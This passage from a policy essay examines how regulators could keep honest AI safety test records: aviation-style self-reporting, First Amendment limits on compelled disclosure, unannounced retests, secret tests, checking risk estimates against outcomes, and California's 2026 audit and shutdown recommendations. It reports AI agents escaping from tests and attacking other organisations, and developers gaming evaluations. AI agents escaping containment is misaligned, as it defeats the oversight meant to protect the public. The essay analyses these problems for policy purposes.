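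The other remedy, limited protection for companies that report their own bad findings, comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from reports and shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives its penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as it didn't involve a crime or an accident and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years.

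Under a separate scheme for airlines, an airline can avoid a fine if it discovers its own violation, tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. The scheme has failed at least once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required fuselage inspections on 46 planes, but it kept flying them for days while a sympathetic FAA supervisor ignored the violation. The airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

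Under a similar rule for AI, a company that found the 45 miscounted crashes itself could escape a fine by promptly reporting them, correcting the figure and preserving the logs. It should still face the consequences of the corrected result, which would bar release, and the rule shouldn't protect deliberate falsification. Kolt and colleagues proposed legal protection for companies that report in good faith, but no frontier AI law includes a scheme as detailed as the FAA's. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. For example, a report that hundreds of agents had escaped during a cyber test in July would identify the company even if its name were removed.

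### Whether a required record is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The same month, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, alleging among other things that the law compelled the company's speech.

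Courts most readily accept disclosure rules that cover plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The state could require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception, such as telling shoppers where meat comes from.

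In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against a California law that made pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about abortion services. The majority said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Xavier Becerra, who defended the law as attorney general, is now California's governor-elect and will have to decide which AI disclosure rules to sign.

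Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California bear more directly on risk reports:

- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation. It held that these reports would express opinions on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.
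- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. It didn't matter that the reports would go only to the state. But the court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

Under these cases, a state could probably require a developer to disclose that a model succeeded in 72 of 355 valid runs, because that statement is factual. The developer would have a stronger argument against having to publish an opinion that the remaining risk was acceptable, or to place its model in a state-defined risk tier. It could also argue that a test of whether a model explains dangerous biology is a test of speech, although the government's interest in preventing a pandemic would weigh heavily against that argument. No court appears to have decided whether SB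 53 violates the First Amendment.

Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to keep and produce evidence of what they did, and by asking for fewer published judgements. American companies already keep payroll, safety and securities records under many laws. Inspection rules need care because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, without a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the registers.

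This approach would give a regulator good evidence about each test, but perhaps not the company's view of what the tests meant. That view is useful because the regulator can later hold the company to it.

### Keeping records from becoming paperwork

A developer could comply with every rule above and still fill its records with easy tests. Advance registration would show that a test took place, but not whether it was any good. Four other rules could make it harder for a developer to shape the records to look good.

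The simplest check is an unannounced retest. A regulator opens ordinary customer accounts, runs a sample of the reported tasks and compares the results with the developer's figures for the model with its safeguards on. If the developer reported 12 successes in 400 runs and the regulator got 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. EU product-safety law already lets inspectors obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act gives the AI Office the same powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office could therefore probably test a company's chatbot this way, though it isn't known to have done so. A retest can't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the developer might detect and block the regulator's accounts, since its safeguards are designed to block hackers.

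Developers find it harder to prepare a model for particular questions when they haven't seen the test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a public benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run some of their own tests on unreleased models, but under voluntary agreements. A secret test also becomes less useful once it has been run, because the developer's servers receive every question. The regulator then has to write new tasks and show that they are about as hard as the old ones.

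A regulator could also compare the estimates in risk reports with what later happened. Suppose ten developers each estimate a 1% chance that an agent will escape from a test environment in the coming year, and agents escape at three of them. If the estimates were right and the escapes were independent, the chance of three or more would be about one in 9,000. The regulator would have good reason to reopen all ten assessments. Developers rarely publish such probabilities, so a law would have to require them. Incident reports would also have to cover near misses, because catastrophes are too rare to test the estimates. No frontier AI law yet requires this comparison. California's recommendations come closest by proposing wider incident reporting and an investigation after every emergency shutdown.

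The last rule would require a developer to explain why it dropped any measure. Public companies in the United States already have a similar duty when they choose a new accounting method. They have to explain why the new method is preferable and usually have to recalculate earlier years' results. They also file a letter with the SEC in which their auditor states whether it agrees. An AI developer could likewise have to report the results of the old and new tests together for one model, with an auditor's opinion on whether the change weakened the safety limit. SB 53 would need an amendment to extend this duty to tests that a framework never named. Some explanations would still be boilerplate, and old tests may be expensive to maintain.

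### California's November recommendations

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to introduce outside audits and an emergency shutdown capability, both in the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November.

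Most importantly, the state, rather than each company, would set the baseline standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. A developer could then no longer escape a limit by rewriting its own framework before a release. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and have enough access to a model to apply them.

The report also takes up the auditors' dependence on their clients. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, and that it be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Other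 recommendations would:

- shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and widen the range of incidents that developers must report;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees;
- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development;
- let officials order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with review by a court afterwards.

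The shutdown power would make test records more useful to both sides. A developer that wanted a judge to lift a shutdown order would need to show what its model had done, which would be hard if the developer had deleted the logs.

The governor's announcement doesn't mention a duty on developers to keep raw test outputs. California's new registration law for auditors may partly fill this gap. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register and keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. If an auditor copied the 400 transcripts into its own file, they would survive even if the developer deleted the originals, but any transcripts the auditor never saw could still be lost.

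Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If Congress passed Section 9(b) in its original form before California adopted the new rules on audits and incident reports, the section would probably block them.
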